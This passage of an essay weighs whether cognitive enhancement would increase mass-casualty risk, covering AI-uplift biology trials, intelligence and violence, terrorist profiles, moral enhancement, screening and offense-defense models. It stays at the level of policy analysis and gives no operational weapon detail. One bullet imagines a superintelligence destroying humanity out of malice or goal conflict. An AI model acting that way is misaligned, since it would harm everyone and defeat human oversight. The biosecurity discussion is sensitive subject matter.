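Among people who had only the internet, those with higher reasoning scores were more likely to grow cells successfully (odds ratio 1.95). If that ratio applied to each standard deviation of reasoning ability, a gain of 30 IQ points would raise the success rate from 55 per cent to about 82 per cent. But the result was exploratory and had a wide margin of error, and too few people completed the harder tasks to test whether reasoning helped with those.

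AI help is an imperfect stand-in for enhancement. Enhanced people would be better at noticing wrong answers and correcting their own mistakes in the lab, and they could keep learning for years rather than eight weeks. In these respects, the trials probably understate the effect of enhancement.

In other respects the trials overstate how much cognitive enhancement would help an attacker. An AI system comes with a large store of facts that an enhanced newcomer would still have to learn. The researchers in the larger trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory, all the materials and an hourly wage, and participants had nothing to hide. A real attacker would have to find the equipment, materials and money, and keep the work secret. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world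 effects.

Chan and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that AI mainly helps with digital tasks, and that physical work and tacit knowledge remain substantial barriers. They also suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The same could be true of enhancement, which would give a trained person more knowledge to reason with.

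### Yudkowsky's falling minimum

Yudkowsky joked that the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by a point every 18 months. He was playing on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The serious idea behind the joke is that each generation of scientists turns difficult discoveries into textbook knowledge, kits and software that people who could never have made those discoveries can use.

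As a forecast, the remark gives a rate but no starting point. If the minimum was 250 when he made it, nobody would be intelligent enough to destroy the world for a very long time. Nobody has observed the minimum, because nobody has destroyed the world. The one-point figure is part of the joke and doesn't come from data.

For the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world to keep falling, a method of destroying it would have to exist, and the know-how would have to keep getting easier to use. The other requirements would also have to become easier to meet, or at least not harder. The IQ needed to design a simple nuclear bomb has probably fallen a long way since 1945, but the difficulty of getting the material still stops people who could design one. Defences would have to improve more slowly than methods of attack, because a vaccine or a better detection system can raise the minimum again. Intelligence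 would also have to be able to substitute for practice, because otherwise an IQ score alone would not show who is dangerous.

Where these conditions hold, the effects of enhancement and the falling minimum add together. Over 15 years the minimum would fall by ten points. If everyone gained 15 points during that time, people who started 25 points below the original minimum would reach the new one.

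### When intelligence is the binding constraint

Lack of intelligence is most likely to be what stops an attacker when the materials are easy to get without attracting attention and the hard part is working out what to do. It is also more likely to be the obstacle if one person can do all the work, and if failed attempts are cheap and safe enough to learn from.

Nuclear weapons, which need scarce material, do not meet these conditions. Attacks on computer systems come much closer, because the attacker needs little more than a computer, can practise in private and gets quick feedback. It is doubtful, though, whether such an attack could devastate civilization. Biological attacks fall between the two. Aum's failures and the novice trials suggest that poor reasoning, lack of practice and bad organisation all hold people back, and that removing only one would often leave the others in place.

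An enhanced person might overcome several of these obstacles at once. Aum had to choose between keeping its secret and recruiting people with the right skills. Someone who could master several fields alone would not face that choice, and would have no colleagues to manage or silence. This is the strongest reason to think enhancement could matter more than the AI trials imply, because those trials tested separate tasks in a laboratory that someone else had already organised.

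Lack of intelligence is probably closest to being the only obstacle for people who already have scientific training, bench experience and lawful access to equipment, but who can't yet solve the hardest problems. For any weapon that requires such a background, the threshold model's totals are too high, but its multipliers could still apply within that group.

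## Whether more intelligent people would be less willing to destroy

An attacker has to be willing as well as able. In the threshold model, one person in a million is willing, however intelligent people become. If intelligence made people much less inclined to mass murder, enhancement might partly solve the problem it creates. More intelligent people commit less ordinary violence, but there is hardly any evidence about the very few who would devastate a civilization.

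### Ordinary violence and cooperation

Nearly all young men in Sweden used to take an intelligence test at 18 for military service. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) matched the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with their convictions for violent crime up to 2009. Men with higher scores were less likely to have a conviction, and allowing for their parents' social position made almost no difference to this association.

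Brothers usually share a home, a neighbourhood and many genes, so comparing them removes much of the influence of family. Among full brothers the association was about half as strong as among all the men (a regression coefficient of −0.10 compared with −0.19), so family background seems to explain much of the association. The rest could be due to intelligence or to something else that differs between brothers, such as a head injury in childhood.

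Convictions are also an imperfect measure of violence, since more intelligent offenders may be better at not getting caught. Many violent crimes are impulsive, and someone who loses his temper in a bar has little in common with someone who spends two years growing a pathogen. The self-control that prevents a bar fight would help a person carry out a project that long.

Experiments on cooperation have a similar limitation. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), by the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos, describes an experiment that grouped volunteers by their scores on a reasoning test. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Pairs played repeatedly, so a player who betrayed a partner could lose that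 partner's future cooperation. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation then became almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. When the researchers made each game likely to end sooner, so that players had less to lose by betrayal, the difference disappeared.

So the more intelligent players were apparently better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them, and not necessarily kinder. That should help in a Type-2 vulnerability, where ordinary people and governments respond to incentives. It offers little reassurance about people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it, because they don't expect to benefit from anyone's future cooperation.

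### What terrorists studied

Terrorists are a closer match for people who would be willing to cause mass destruction, and they are often better educated than their neighbours. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková examined biographies of 129 members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah who had died in action. About 47 per cent had at least a secondary education, compared with 38 per cent of Lebanese people of similar age. The Hezbollah members were also slightly less likely to come from poor families.

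For *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected information on 497 violent Islamists from the Muslim world. Of the 207 who had gone to university and whose subject was known, 93 had studied engineering, far more than engineers' share of students would predict. Gambetta and Hertog doubt that groups simply recruited engineers to build bombs. They put more weight on career hopes frustrated by stagnant economies, and on a liking for order and clear answers that draws some people to both engineering and rigid ideologies.

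Neither study measured intelligence, and years of schooling are a rough substitute for it. Militant groups also choose their members. If they turn away less capable volunteers, their members will be better educated than the population even if education doesn't make people more willing to join. The figures therefore show that educated people sometimes become terrorists, but not that intelligence makes people more likely to do so.

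Under Gambetta and Hertog's explanation, enhancement might also increase people's willingness to destroy. If millions of people became capable of work that the economy could not offer them, many might feel cheated of the careers they had expected. This would matter even if only a few of them became violent.

### Why averages reveal so little

The Swedish study is very large by the standards of psychology, but it is too small to show whether the share of very intelligent people who would destroy a city is one in a million, one in a hundred million or zero. If one person in a million would do so, the expected number among the study's 700,514 men is 0.7. Among the roughly 16,000 who would have had an IQ above 130, it is 0.016.

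Extrapolating from ordinary violence requires a guess about how people come to belong to the apocalyptic residual. Suppose that the inclination to mass murder follows a normal curve, that the residual is the millionth of people most inclined to it, and that the inclination correlates at −0.2 with intelligence. Only about one in 140 million people with an IQ of 160 would then belong to the residual. If enhanced people became like those who already had their new level of intelligence, then after a gain of 30 points for everybody the expected number of attackers would be about one, compared with 182 in the threshold model.

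If people instead enter the residual through psychosis, a grievance or a religious conversion, and these affect people regardless of intelligence, the expected number would stay at 182. The Swedish data are compatible with both accounts.

Even if more intelligent people are less willing to destroy, enhancement would increase the danger almost as fast as it would without that link. People with IQs above 160 today would already be unusually peaceful, so the expected number of attackers would start at about 0.0015, and a 30-point gain would multiply it more than 600-fold. The link would not by itself produce the 720-fold fall in willingness among able people that the break-even calculation requires to cancel the effect of that gain, because someone raised to 160 would become about as peaceful as people already at that level. The world would still start out safer, which might be enough.

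### Theodore Kaczynski

Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, shows that a person can be both highly intelligent and willing to destroy. He entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate in mathematics and was teaching at Berkeley by 25. As a child he reportedly scored 167 on an IQ test, above the model's threshold of 160, though he scored 136 on a different test before his trial in 1998. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23.

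*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) argues that Kaczynski wanted to bring down technological civilization but not to kill everyone. He would probably have used a device that could bring it down if he had had one. His manifesto set out his reasons at length, so he had clearly thought about the question, but this had not led him to value industrial society.

Kaczynski is only one man, so his case can't establish a rate. It also supports the doubts about whether a lack of intelligence is what limits attackers. He was a gifted mathematician who worked alone for 17 years, and his weapons remained small bombs. He had no training in biology and lived in a cabin without electricity, and more intelligence would not have given him a laboratory.

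### Who would press the button

Torres thinks that writers on catastrophic risk have paid far too much attention to weapons and too little to the people who might use them. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In one, almost every citizen can get a weapon that could destroy the world. In the other, a quarter of the population has access to the only such weapon. The first world may be safer, despite having more weapons, because its people are peaceful.

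To identify dangerous people, Torres imagines that everybody on Earth has access to a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. Someone who pressed a button that caused human extinction would have to want everyone else dead and also not mind dying. This excludes most terrorists and nearly all governments, because they want to rule or change the world and need to survive to do it. Torres sorts the remaining candidates, together with some who might permanently cripple civilization without ending humanity, into five types:

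- A superintelligence might destroy humanity out of malice, or because people stood in the way of some other goal.
- "Idiosyncratic actors" have private motives such as revenge. Torres's examples include the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999. Torres suspects that this type has the most potential members.
- Ecoterrorists might want to save other species from humanity, or, like Kaczynski, to end industrial society.
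- Religious terrorists might believe that the world has to be destroyed before it can be saved.
- Rogue states are unlikely to seek extinction, but one that conquered the world might leave it permanently worse off.

Except for superintelligence, these types have motives that higher intelligence might weaken or strengthen. A cleverer person might see through a prophecy or respond better to an insult. But Torres reports that the largest group within the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, consists of well-educated men who are comfortable with technology. The belief that humanity is destroying other species is also largely accurate, so better reasoning would not remove it, and peaceful environmentalists differ from murderous ones mostly in their values.

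Torres notes that no major sect has wanted to kill both everyone else and itself. That is mildly reassuring about extinction, but Bostrom's definition of devastation requires only the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a long economic collapse. A later classification in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) fits this definition better. It sorts dangerous people by whether they aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilization, set off an apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. People with any of the first three aims could cause devastation while hoping to survive it, and they probably far outnumber those who want everybody dead.

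### Moral enhancement and its critics

If intelligence doesn't reliably improve motives, another option is to improve them directly, as Persson and Savulescu proposed. Candidate treatments include oxytocin (a hormone that affects trust), certain antidepressants, the blood-pressure drug propranolol, and eventually genetic changes. Nobody has shown that any of these would make a potential mass murderer harmless.

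Hardcastle (2018), in *Lone Wolf Terrorists and the Impotence of Moral Enhancement*, doubts that stronger moral feelings would help, because many lone attackers already have them. They often feel intense empathy for the suffering of a community they have adopted, and believe they are righting a terrible injustice. One of Hardcastle's cases is Christopher Cornell, a young man from Ohio who received a 30-year sentence for plotting to attack the US Capitol. More empathy might have made someone like him angrier. Moral enhancement also presupposes some agreement about what is good, but Cornell was sure that God was on his side.

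This objection works best against treatments that increase empathy for the people the recipient already cares about. Persson and Savulescu could answer that they want a broader altruism, which would extend to the victims in the Capitol. But concern for everyone can also be dangerous. Some philosophers have held that morality requires only the reduction of suffering. In 1958 R. N. Smart pointed out that, on this view, a ruler who could painlessly kill everyone would have a duty to do it, since the dead do not suffer. Very few people would act on such a view, but a few could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

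Agar (2014) argues in *Moral Bioenhancement and the Utilitarian Catastrophe* that good moral judgement depends on several capacities working together, and that a drug is likely to strengthen some and leave others unchanged. Agar, a philosopher who does not oppose all enhancement, expects the resulting imbalance to worsen the threats from climate change and weapons of mass destruction. For example, a person who cared more about humanity's total welfare but had no stronger aversion to killing might become more willing to sacrifice people for it.

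All these critics assume that intelligence and morality can improve separately. Carter and Gordon question this in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. They argue that enhancing a mind means aiming at its flourishing, which involves more than knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorizes sports statistics until he can no longer manage his friendships or make ordinary decisions. Derek knows more facts than most people, but his mind is hardly flourishing, because he lacks wisdom. Most philosophers who write about wisdom think that a wise person cannot be wicked. If they are right, anything that made people wiser would also make them morally better.

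Conversely, Carter and Gordon argue that moral enhancement has to improve some thinking, because it aims to improve emotions such as gratitude and, on a widely held view, emotions involve judgements. To be grateful to someone, for example, is partly to judge that the person has done you a favour.

These are good reasons not to treat the two words as names for separate faculties, but they don't make an increase in IQ any safer. A treatment that added 30 points without adding wisdom might fall short of Carter and Gordon's ideal of cognitive flourishing, but it would still help its recipients solve the technical problems in making a weapon. Carter and Gordon don't claim that cognitive enhancement is enough to make people moral. They advise asking what each treatment does instead of arguing over labels. For instance, does it lead people to treat one another better, and does it make destructive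 technology more likely to be created or used?

### Compulsion or choice

Persson and Savulescu argued that moral enhancement should be compulsory because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. In later writings, they have taken no firm position on compulsion. Rakić and Ćirković reject compulsion in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (2016). They think humanity faces three broad possibilities: extinction, a totalitarian state that prevents extinction by controlling everybody, or people choosing to become morally better.

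Rakić and Ćirković are especially critical of the "God machine", which they call a "police machine". In this thought experiment by Savulescu and Persson, a device removes a person's wish to do something gravely immoral as soon as the wish forms. Somebody would have to decide which wishes to remove. Rakić and Ćirković also fear that modern surveillance would make a totalitarian state much more stable than those of the twentieth century.

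Rakić and Ćirković's objection to compulsion is persuasive, but voluntary enhancement still has the problem that Persson and Savulescu identified, which is that the people who most need it may refuse it. If 90 per cent of people accepted a perfectly effective treatment, and would-be attackers were as likely to accept as anyone else, the number of attackers would fall by 90 per cent. If the would-be attackers were all among the 10 per cent who refused, it wouldn't fall at all. Rakić and Ćirković claim only that voluntary enhancement might significantly lower the risk.

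Rakić and Ćirković also argue that if morally enhanced beings decided it was right to obliterate ordinary humans, that judgement would be morally superior to ordinary humans' wish to go on living. They think such a decision is unlikely, but the argument undermines their case as a plan for survival, because most people who want protection from extinction would not accept a remedy that might create beings who endorse it.

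### When one attacker is enough

Even a treatment that worked on nearly everyone might not prevent a Type-1 catastrophe. Bostrom observes that with some technologies, a single willing person anywhere would be enough to cause one, so reducing the number of such people achieves nothing unless it reaches zero. He finds it hard to imagine an intervention that would reduce it to zero, short of re-engineering human nature everywhere.

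In the threshold model, moral enhancement would have to dissuade almost every potential attacker to make an attack unlikely. After a gain of 30 points, there are 182 expected attackers. Reducing the chance of at least one to 10 per cent would require lowering the expected number to about 0.1, which means dissuading 99.94 per cent of them. Dissuading 99 per cent would leave 1.8 expected attackers and an 84 per cent chance of at least one.

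Bostrom is more hopeful about Type-2a vulnerabilities, in which only a few powerful states can cause the devastation. Two nuclear powers would have much less to fear if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In Type-2b cases, where many people each do a little damage for private gain, he expects even a large increase in altruism to help only in a narrow range of cases. For example, if people used to require a gain of 1 per cent of their income to do the damage and now require 2 per cent, the change prevents disaster only if the gain on offer lies between those two figures.

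Moral enhancement would protect against lone attackers only if it worked on the people who might attack, and they are the people it is least likely to reach. A society of kinder people would still be safer in many other ways, and milder governments might prevent a nuclear war.

### Choosing who is enhanced

An alternative is to leave most people's motives alone and restrict who receives cognitive enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese propose doing this in two stages. In the first, only researchers trying to develop moral enhancement would receive cognitive enhancement, under regulation. The second stage would begin only if they made moral enhancement safe and effective. Anyone could then have it, and governments would encourage but not require it. Cognitive enhancement would also become available to members of the public who had already accepted moral enhancement.

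This gives people a selfish reason to become more moral, which partly answers the worry that those who need moral enhancement won't want it. Someone who refused would remain at their present level of ability. The proposal therefore has to reach only those would-be attackers who want to become more intelligent.

Gordon and Ragonese consider the possibility that one of the first researchers is evil. They reply that people who want to destroy humanity are so rare that a small, carefully chosen group is very unlikely to include one, and they would add psychological profiling to look for deeply disturbed candidates. They accept that the method might leak to the public, but think this is less dangerous than having no moral enhancement. They say that a plan doesn't have to eliminate the risk to be a serious response to the threat.

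Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recommend something similar for a different purpose. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest enhancing a team of researchers to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. They believe that people made a step or two smarter than Einstein would keep roughly the same emotions and motives as everyone else. They expect problems of trust to be manageable if the recipients began as "visibly altruistic and charitable", became smarter slowly, and worked in a well-designed institution. They concede that worrying about a power grab is reasonable.

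Enhancing people slowly has an advantage over examining them once, because colleagues can watch how each person changes and stop if something goes wrong. But Yudkowsky and Soares set their conditions for a small team with extraordinary responsibilities. Unlike Gordon and Ragonese, they offer no plan for enhancing the public.

### Screening errors

Both proposals would get most of their safety from the small number of people involved. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a team of 1,000 has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including such a person before any screening. The risk is higher if dangerous people apply on purpose. If five determined attackers were among 5,000 applicants for those 1,000 places, random selection would admit one of them on average. A test that caught 99 per cent of them would reduce the average to about 0.01, but it would have to work on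 people who were trying to hide their intentions.

A patient and intelligent person can fake altruism. Sincere altruism can also be dangerous, as Hardcastle's attackers suggest. Institutions also miss warnings that are already on file. Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, held a security clearance for years. After his death, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him.

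Errors matter far more when testing a whole population. Suppose a test identifies 99 per cent of would-be attackers and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless people, which is much better than could be expected of any real test of character. Of the 182 million people who would reach the threshold after a gain of 30 points, it would exclude about 1.8 million, of whom about 180, or one in 10,000, would be dangerous. About two attackers would pass the test.

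Making moral enhancement a condition leads to the same figure if the treatment fails in 1 per cent of recipients. Using both safeguards would reduce the expected number of attackers to about 0.02 if their failures were independent. But the failures might well not be independent, because a person with a fixed delusion or an unusual ideology might both deceive the examiners and not respond to the drug.

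The second stage of Gordon and Ragonese's proposal also requires evidence that moral enhancement works. A trial with a few thousand volunteers could show that it made people more generous on average, but not that it worked on a type of person who occurs once in a million, since the trial would probably include none. Researchers could test it on violent offenders instead, but they would have to assume that what restrains a violent robber would also restrain someone like Kaczynski.

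Both proposals also assume that the recipients are adults whose character can be examined. But the genetic methods that could most plausibly produce strong enhancement work on embryos, which have no record of altruism and can't volunteer. Parents could accept moral enhancement on a child's behalf, if a genetic form of it existed, and teachers could watch the child grow up. But by the time anyone could judge the child's character, the cognitive enhancement couldn't be reversed.

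## Whether a more intelligent society could protect itself

Screening and moral enhancement would protect people by keeping dangerous individuals from becoming more capable. Cognitive enhancement might also protect them by making everyone else better at stopping an attack. In the threshold model, a gain of 15 points produces 11 expected attackers and almost 10.8 million equally able people who would rather prevent an attack, or about a million potential defenders for each attacker. This ratio is no better than it was before enhancement, so whether society becomes safer depends on what the defenders can do with their ability.

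### The case for enhancement as protection

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* gives his reasons for thinking that more intelligent people would reduce existential risk, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects every reason he can think of why they might increase it. Both essays are about the risk that somebody builds a misaligned AI. They don't discuss bombs or pathogens, and only some of the arguments apply to those.

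His shortest argument is the reversal test, which he takes from earlier work by Bostrom. Anyone who thinks that raising intelligence would be dangerous should ask whether lowering it would make the world safer. If it wouldn't, the present level would have to be the safest possible one, which would be a strange coincidence. Benson-Tilsen is sure that lowering intelligence wouldn't reduce the risk from AI. The answer is less obvious for a Type-1 vulnerability. In the threshold model, lowering everyone's intelligence by 15 points would leave only about 2,300 people able to use the technology and practically no attackers. Hardly anyone would recommend this, because it would also leave fewer people able to deal with a natural pandemic. Still, the test alone can't show that enhancement is safe.

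His argument about ideas carries over better. Like Persson and Savulescu, he thinks it is easier to harm than to benefit, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Because good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones, he expects greater intelligence to help more with the good ones. Foresight is also more valuable to defenders than to attackers, because society has to get some things right at the first attempt. People trying to cause a disaster can learn from their failures, as Aum Shinrikyo did, but defenders can't practice on a real release of a deadly agent before they have to prevent the first one.

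This argument assumes that causing harm already takes so little intelligence that more would hardly help an attacker. But if a weapon is just beyond most people's ability, a small gain in intelligence could give an attacker the ability he lacked while only modestly improving work that defenders can already do.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that wide access would strengthen the majority who keep wrongdoers in check, whereas a small enhanced minority might escape everyone else's control. A richer society could spare more people to run regulators and negotiate treaties. More intelligent people might also recognise danger earlier. He imagines someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood and needs to see only the first thousand cases of a pandemic to know how soon to be afraid. Such people might also cause fewer accidents, which matters because researchers can release a pathogen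 through carelessness as well as malice.

### Risks that accumulate and risks that pass

The value of these advantages depends partly on timing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as that of an asteroid strike, lasts as long as the world remains in some condition, so the total risk grows with time. A step risk comes with a single transition, like crossing a minefield, and moving faster does little to reduce it.

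Enhancement would probably speed up technological development. People would spend less time exposed to present dangers but would reach the next dangerous invention sooner. Bostrom points out that speeding up everything equally would make no difference, because the same events would happen in the same order. The effect on safety therefore depends on which processes speed up most. If safety depends on slow experience, such as states learning over generations to avoid war, enhancement would only shorten the time they have to learn. If it depends on foresight and abstract reasoning, more intelligent people could achieve more in less time. Bostrom thinks that controlling a superintelligent AI is a problem of the second kind, and he tentatively concludes that cognitive enhancement is desirable as far as that risk is concerned.

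McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, roughly quantifies the distinction using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. State risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add up to about a 0.003 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per year, or 0.3 per cent per century. Step risks from future technologies other than AI, including engineered pandemics, add up to about 8 per cent this century. These figures are educated guesses, but if they are roughly right, the asteroid risk that Harris mentions is a weak reason to hurry.

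An easy weapon combines both kinds of risk, because its invention is a step but the danger then recurs every year until somebody finds a defence. Enhancement would raise the yearly risk and might shorten the time until a defence is found. Under the earlier assumptions for Sotos's formula, where a single act ends civilization, the chance that somebody acts is about 0.5 per cent a year without enhancement and 19 per cent a year after a gain of 15 points.

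Suppose that ordinary scientists would take 30 years to develop and install a complete defence. Civilization would have an 86 per cent chance of lasting that long. If enhanced scientists worked ten times as fast but there were 43 times as many attackers, the defence would be finished in three years, and civilization would have only a 52 per cent chance of lasting until then. To restore the 86 per cent chance, the scientists would have to work 43 times as fast and finish in about eight months.

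The comparison changes if the weapon doesn't exist yet, since enhanced defenders could then prepare before anyone was able to attack. It also changes if ordinary scientists would never find a defence, because even a risk of 0.5 per cent a year adds up to about 40 per cent over a century.

### Rules that fall behind and capability without wisdom

In the second essay, Benson-Tilsen worries that more capable people would outpace the rules meant to restrain them. Enhancement could supply the difficult ideas that research often needs, but regulation is more often held up while officials come to understand a danger, governments negotiate, and people do a lot of routine work. If enhancement did little for most people already alive, the officials would be no quicker than they are now.

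He thinks enforcement could fail suddenly. Once rule-breakers can consistently outmanoeuvre enforcers, as with tax evasion and pirated media, a rule may stop having much effect. His example is AI research, but biological laboratories could pose the same problem, since an inspector of ordinary ability might not be able to tell what a much more capable scientist's experiment was for. This problem should be worst in the first decades, before members of the enhanced generation become inspectors themselves.

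Enhanced people would also differ from the people existing institutions evolved to deal with. It might be harder for teachers to pass on their values and for investigators to detect lies. Countries might quarrel over enhancement and neglect other dangers. Benson-Tilsen notes that this answers the reversal test, because a society adapted to its present level of intelligence could suffer from a fast change. He doesn't believe all the arguments in the second essay, though some give him pause.

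He also worries that capability could grow faster than wisdom, as if a three-year-old gained an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Enhancement might raise intelligence without raising wisdom, because researchers can measure IQ fairly easily and it is hard to increase a trait that nobody can measure. Carter and Gordon would object that a flourishing mind needs wisdom as well as knowledge, but researchers have no polygenic score for wisdom to guide enhancement.

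One reader of the essay doubts that intelligence helps much with recognising danger, since millions of people have very high IQs and almost none of them work on the risk from AI. This is weak evidence, because they might disagree about the risk or have other obligations, but it is some reason to doubt that enhanced people would notice a threat and act on it. Benson-Tilsen's general answer is that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks too, so more brainpower should eventually improve them. That may be true, but the improvement could come after the first attack.

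### When attack outruns defence

If everybody becomes more intelligent, attackers and defenders both become more capable, much as two armies do when both countries spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who benefits from that. One of their models concerns hidden flaws in software. Both sides search at random, and the attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed:

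expected usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has missed

Suppose a system has ten flaws. If the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero. So a moderate increase in both sides' ability helps the attacker, but a large enough one helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for invasions, because small armies leave gaps in the front that an invader can exploit, while large ones can cover the whole line.

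In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model, defence eventually wins if a full defence at any point defeats an attack there and defenders can eventually cover every point. They doubt that missile defence meets the second condition. If each interceptor has a one-in-ten chance of missing, and both sides fire ten times as many missiles, ten times as many attacking missiles get through.

They left attacks with pathogens for future work. If each possible agent needs its own vaccine or drug, biology looks more like missile defence, because there are too many agents to prepare for. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable AI system for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. Likewise, an enhanced immunologist might be unable to counter an attack by someone much less gifted. The *International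 AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity.

Persson and Savulescu point out that defenders have to stop every attack, because a destroyer needs to succeed only once. But defenders can limit the damage from attacks they fail to prevent. If they could hold every attack to a million deaths, all 182 attackers expected after a 30-point gain would together kill 182 million people. That would be horrific, but well short of the 1.2 billion deaths Bostrom counts as devastation.

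Ability protects people only if they use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's reassuring result about computer security assumes that companies will actually invest in defence. Attackers can also weaken defences that are already in place. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an attacker's investment in AI does this as well as strengthening attacks, and the weakening matters more as defenders come to rely on those defences. Cleverer attackers could weaken the screening of laboratory customers in this way by learning to look legitimate, but they would find it much harder to get around an air filter.

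### Early detection and clean air

A disease that spreads mostly through indoor air might pass from each infected person to three others. Starting from one case, it would infect about 59,000 people in the tenth round of infection. If ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps halved transmission, each person would infect 1.5 others, and the tenth round would include about 58 people. The disease would still be spreading, but there would be much more time to respond. If routine testing then caught it early, and isolating infected people halved transmission again, each person would infect only 0.75 others and the outbreak would die out.

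Neither measure requires predicting which disease is coming. Defenders have to cover the routes by which diseases spread, which are far fewer than the possible agents. That makes Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition about covering every point more plausible. But clean air blocks only one route, and if each infected person normally infected eight others instead of three, the disease would keep spreading despite both measures.

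Enhanced engineers might invent cheaper filters, or tests that recognise an unfamiliar microbe. Most of the remaining work would be funding, installing and maintaining equipment in schools, offices and trains. People of ordinary ability can already do this, and the equipment would reduce colds even if no attack came.

Developing better ventilation carries almost no risk of helping attackers, but some other defences are more dangerous to develop. Making a new pathogen to test a vaccine, for instance, also shows how to make the pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that developing defensive AI tools may also speed up attacks.

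### The unilateralist's curse

A well-meaning person who publishes a dangerous secret could cause a disaster too. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this becomes more likely as more people can act alone. Each person estimates the value of an action with some error, and one serious overestimate is enough for somebody to go ahead. For instance, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin released some in 1859, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

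If each person has a chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the harm is as large as the typical error in estimating it, p is about 16 per cent, and the chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten.

Enhancement would increase the number of people able to act, but it might also improve their judgement. At the threshold model's level of ability, a gain of 15 points multiplies the number by 43. Suppose that four people therefore became 172. If their typical error halved, the chance that at least one of them acted would still be 98 per cent. If it fell to a third, the chance would be 21 per cent, lower than before enhancement. Better reasoning could therefore outweigh the larger numbers, but only if it made people much more accurate. It would help less where they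 disagreed about values rather than facts.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their reasoning, defer to an institution or a vote, or demand more evidence before acting alone. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They lifted the moratorium after a conference at Asilomar the next year produced guidelines. In theory, perfectly rational people could avoid the curse without communicating, by asking what they should believe if everybody else had decided not to act, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually do the calculation. Enhanced people might manage it better, unless they became too confident in their own judgement to try.

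*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the case for conformity, and Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes more than the failures, and that past scholars were often too deferential for other reasons. The objection is persuasive for most discoveries, but it is a poor guide to whether someone should publish a way of killing billions, because one such mistake could outweigh the benefits of centuries of defiance.

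### Defences first or enhancement first

Even if every possible technology eventually arrives, the danger from each one depends on what already exists when it does. For example, a vaccine is far more useful if it exists before the disease spreads. Differential technological development is the policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make the world safer. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

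Cognitive enhancement is hard to place in such a policy because it would speed up both attack and defence. One option is to build defences first and enhance the population afterwards, so that new attackers would face a protected society. The other is to enhance people first, on the grounds that nobody of present ability can build good enough defences. This is Fenton's dilemma with defences in place of moral enhancement.

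McAleese points out that bringing forward a helpful but risky technology such as AI leaves less time to make it safe, and the same problem applies to the second option. Rushing enhancement to get better defences would leave less time to learn how enhanced people behave, whereas slowing down work on dangerous pathogens would give defenders more time without that drawback. Bostrom also warns that developing one technology can lead to another. Research on genetic enhancement would probably improve the tools for editing and building DNA, which might help attackers before the first enhanced child had grown up.

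A compromise would be to enhance only a few thousand people who work on defences, much as Gordon and Ragonese propose for researchers into moral enhancement. This could speed up defence while adding very few possible attackers, if the method didn't spread and the screening worked. It may also come too late. McAleese expects that if AI progress is fast, superintelligence will arrive before the first enhanced researchers are ready, and an aligned superintelligence might build the defences itself.

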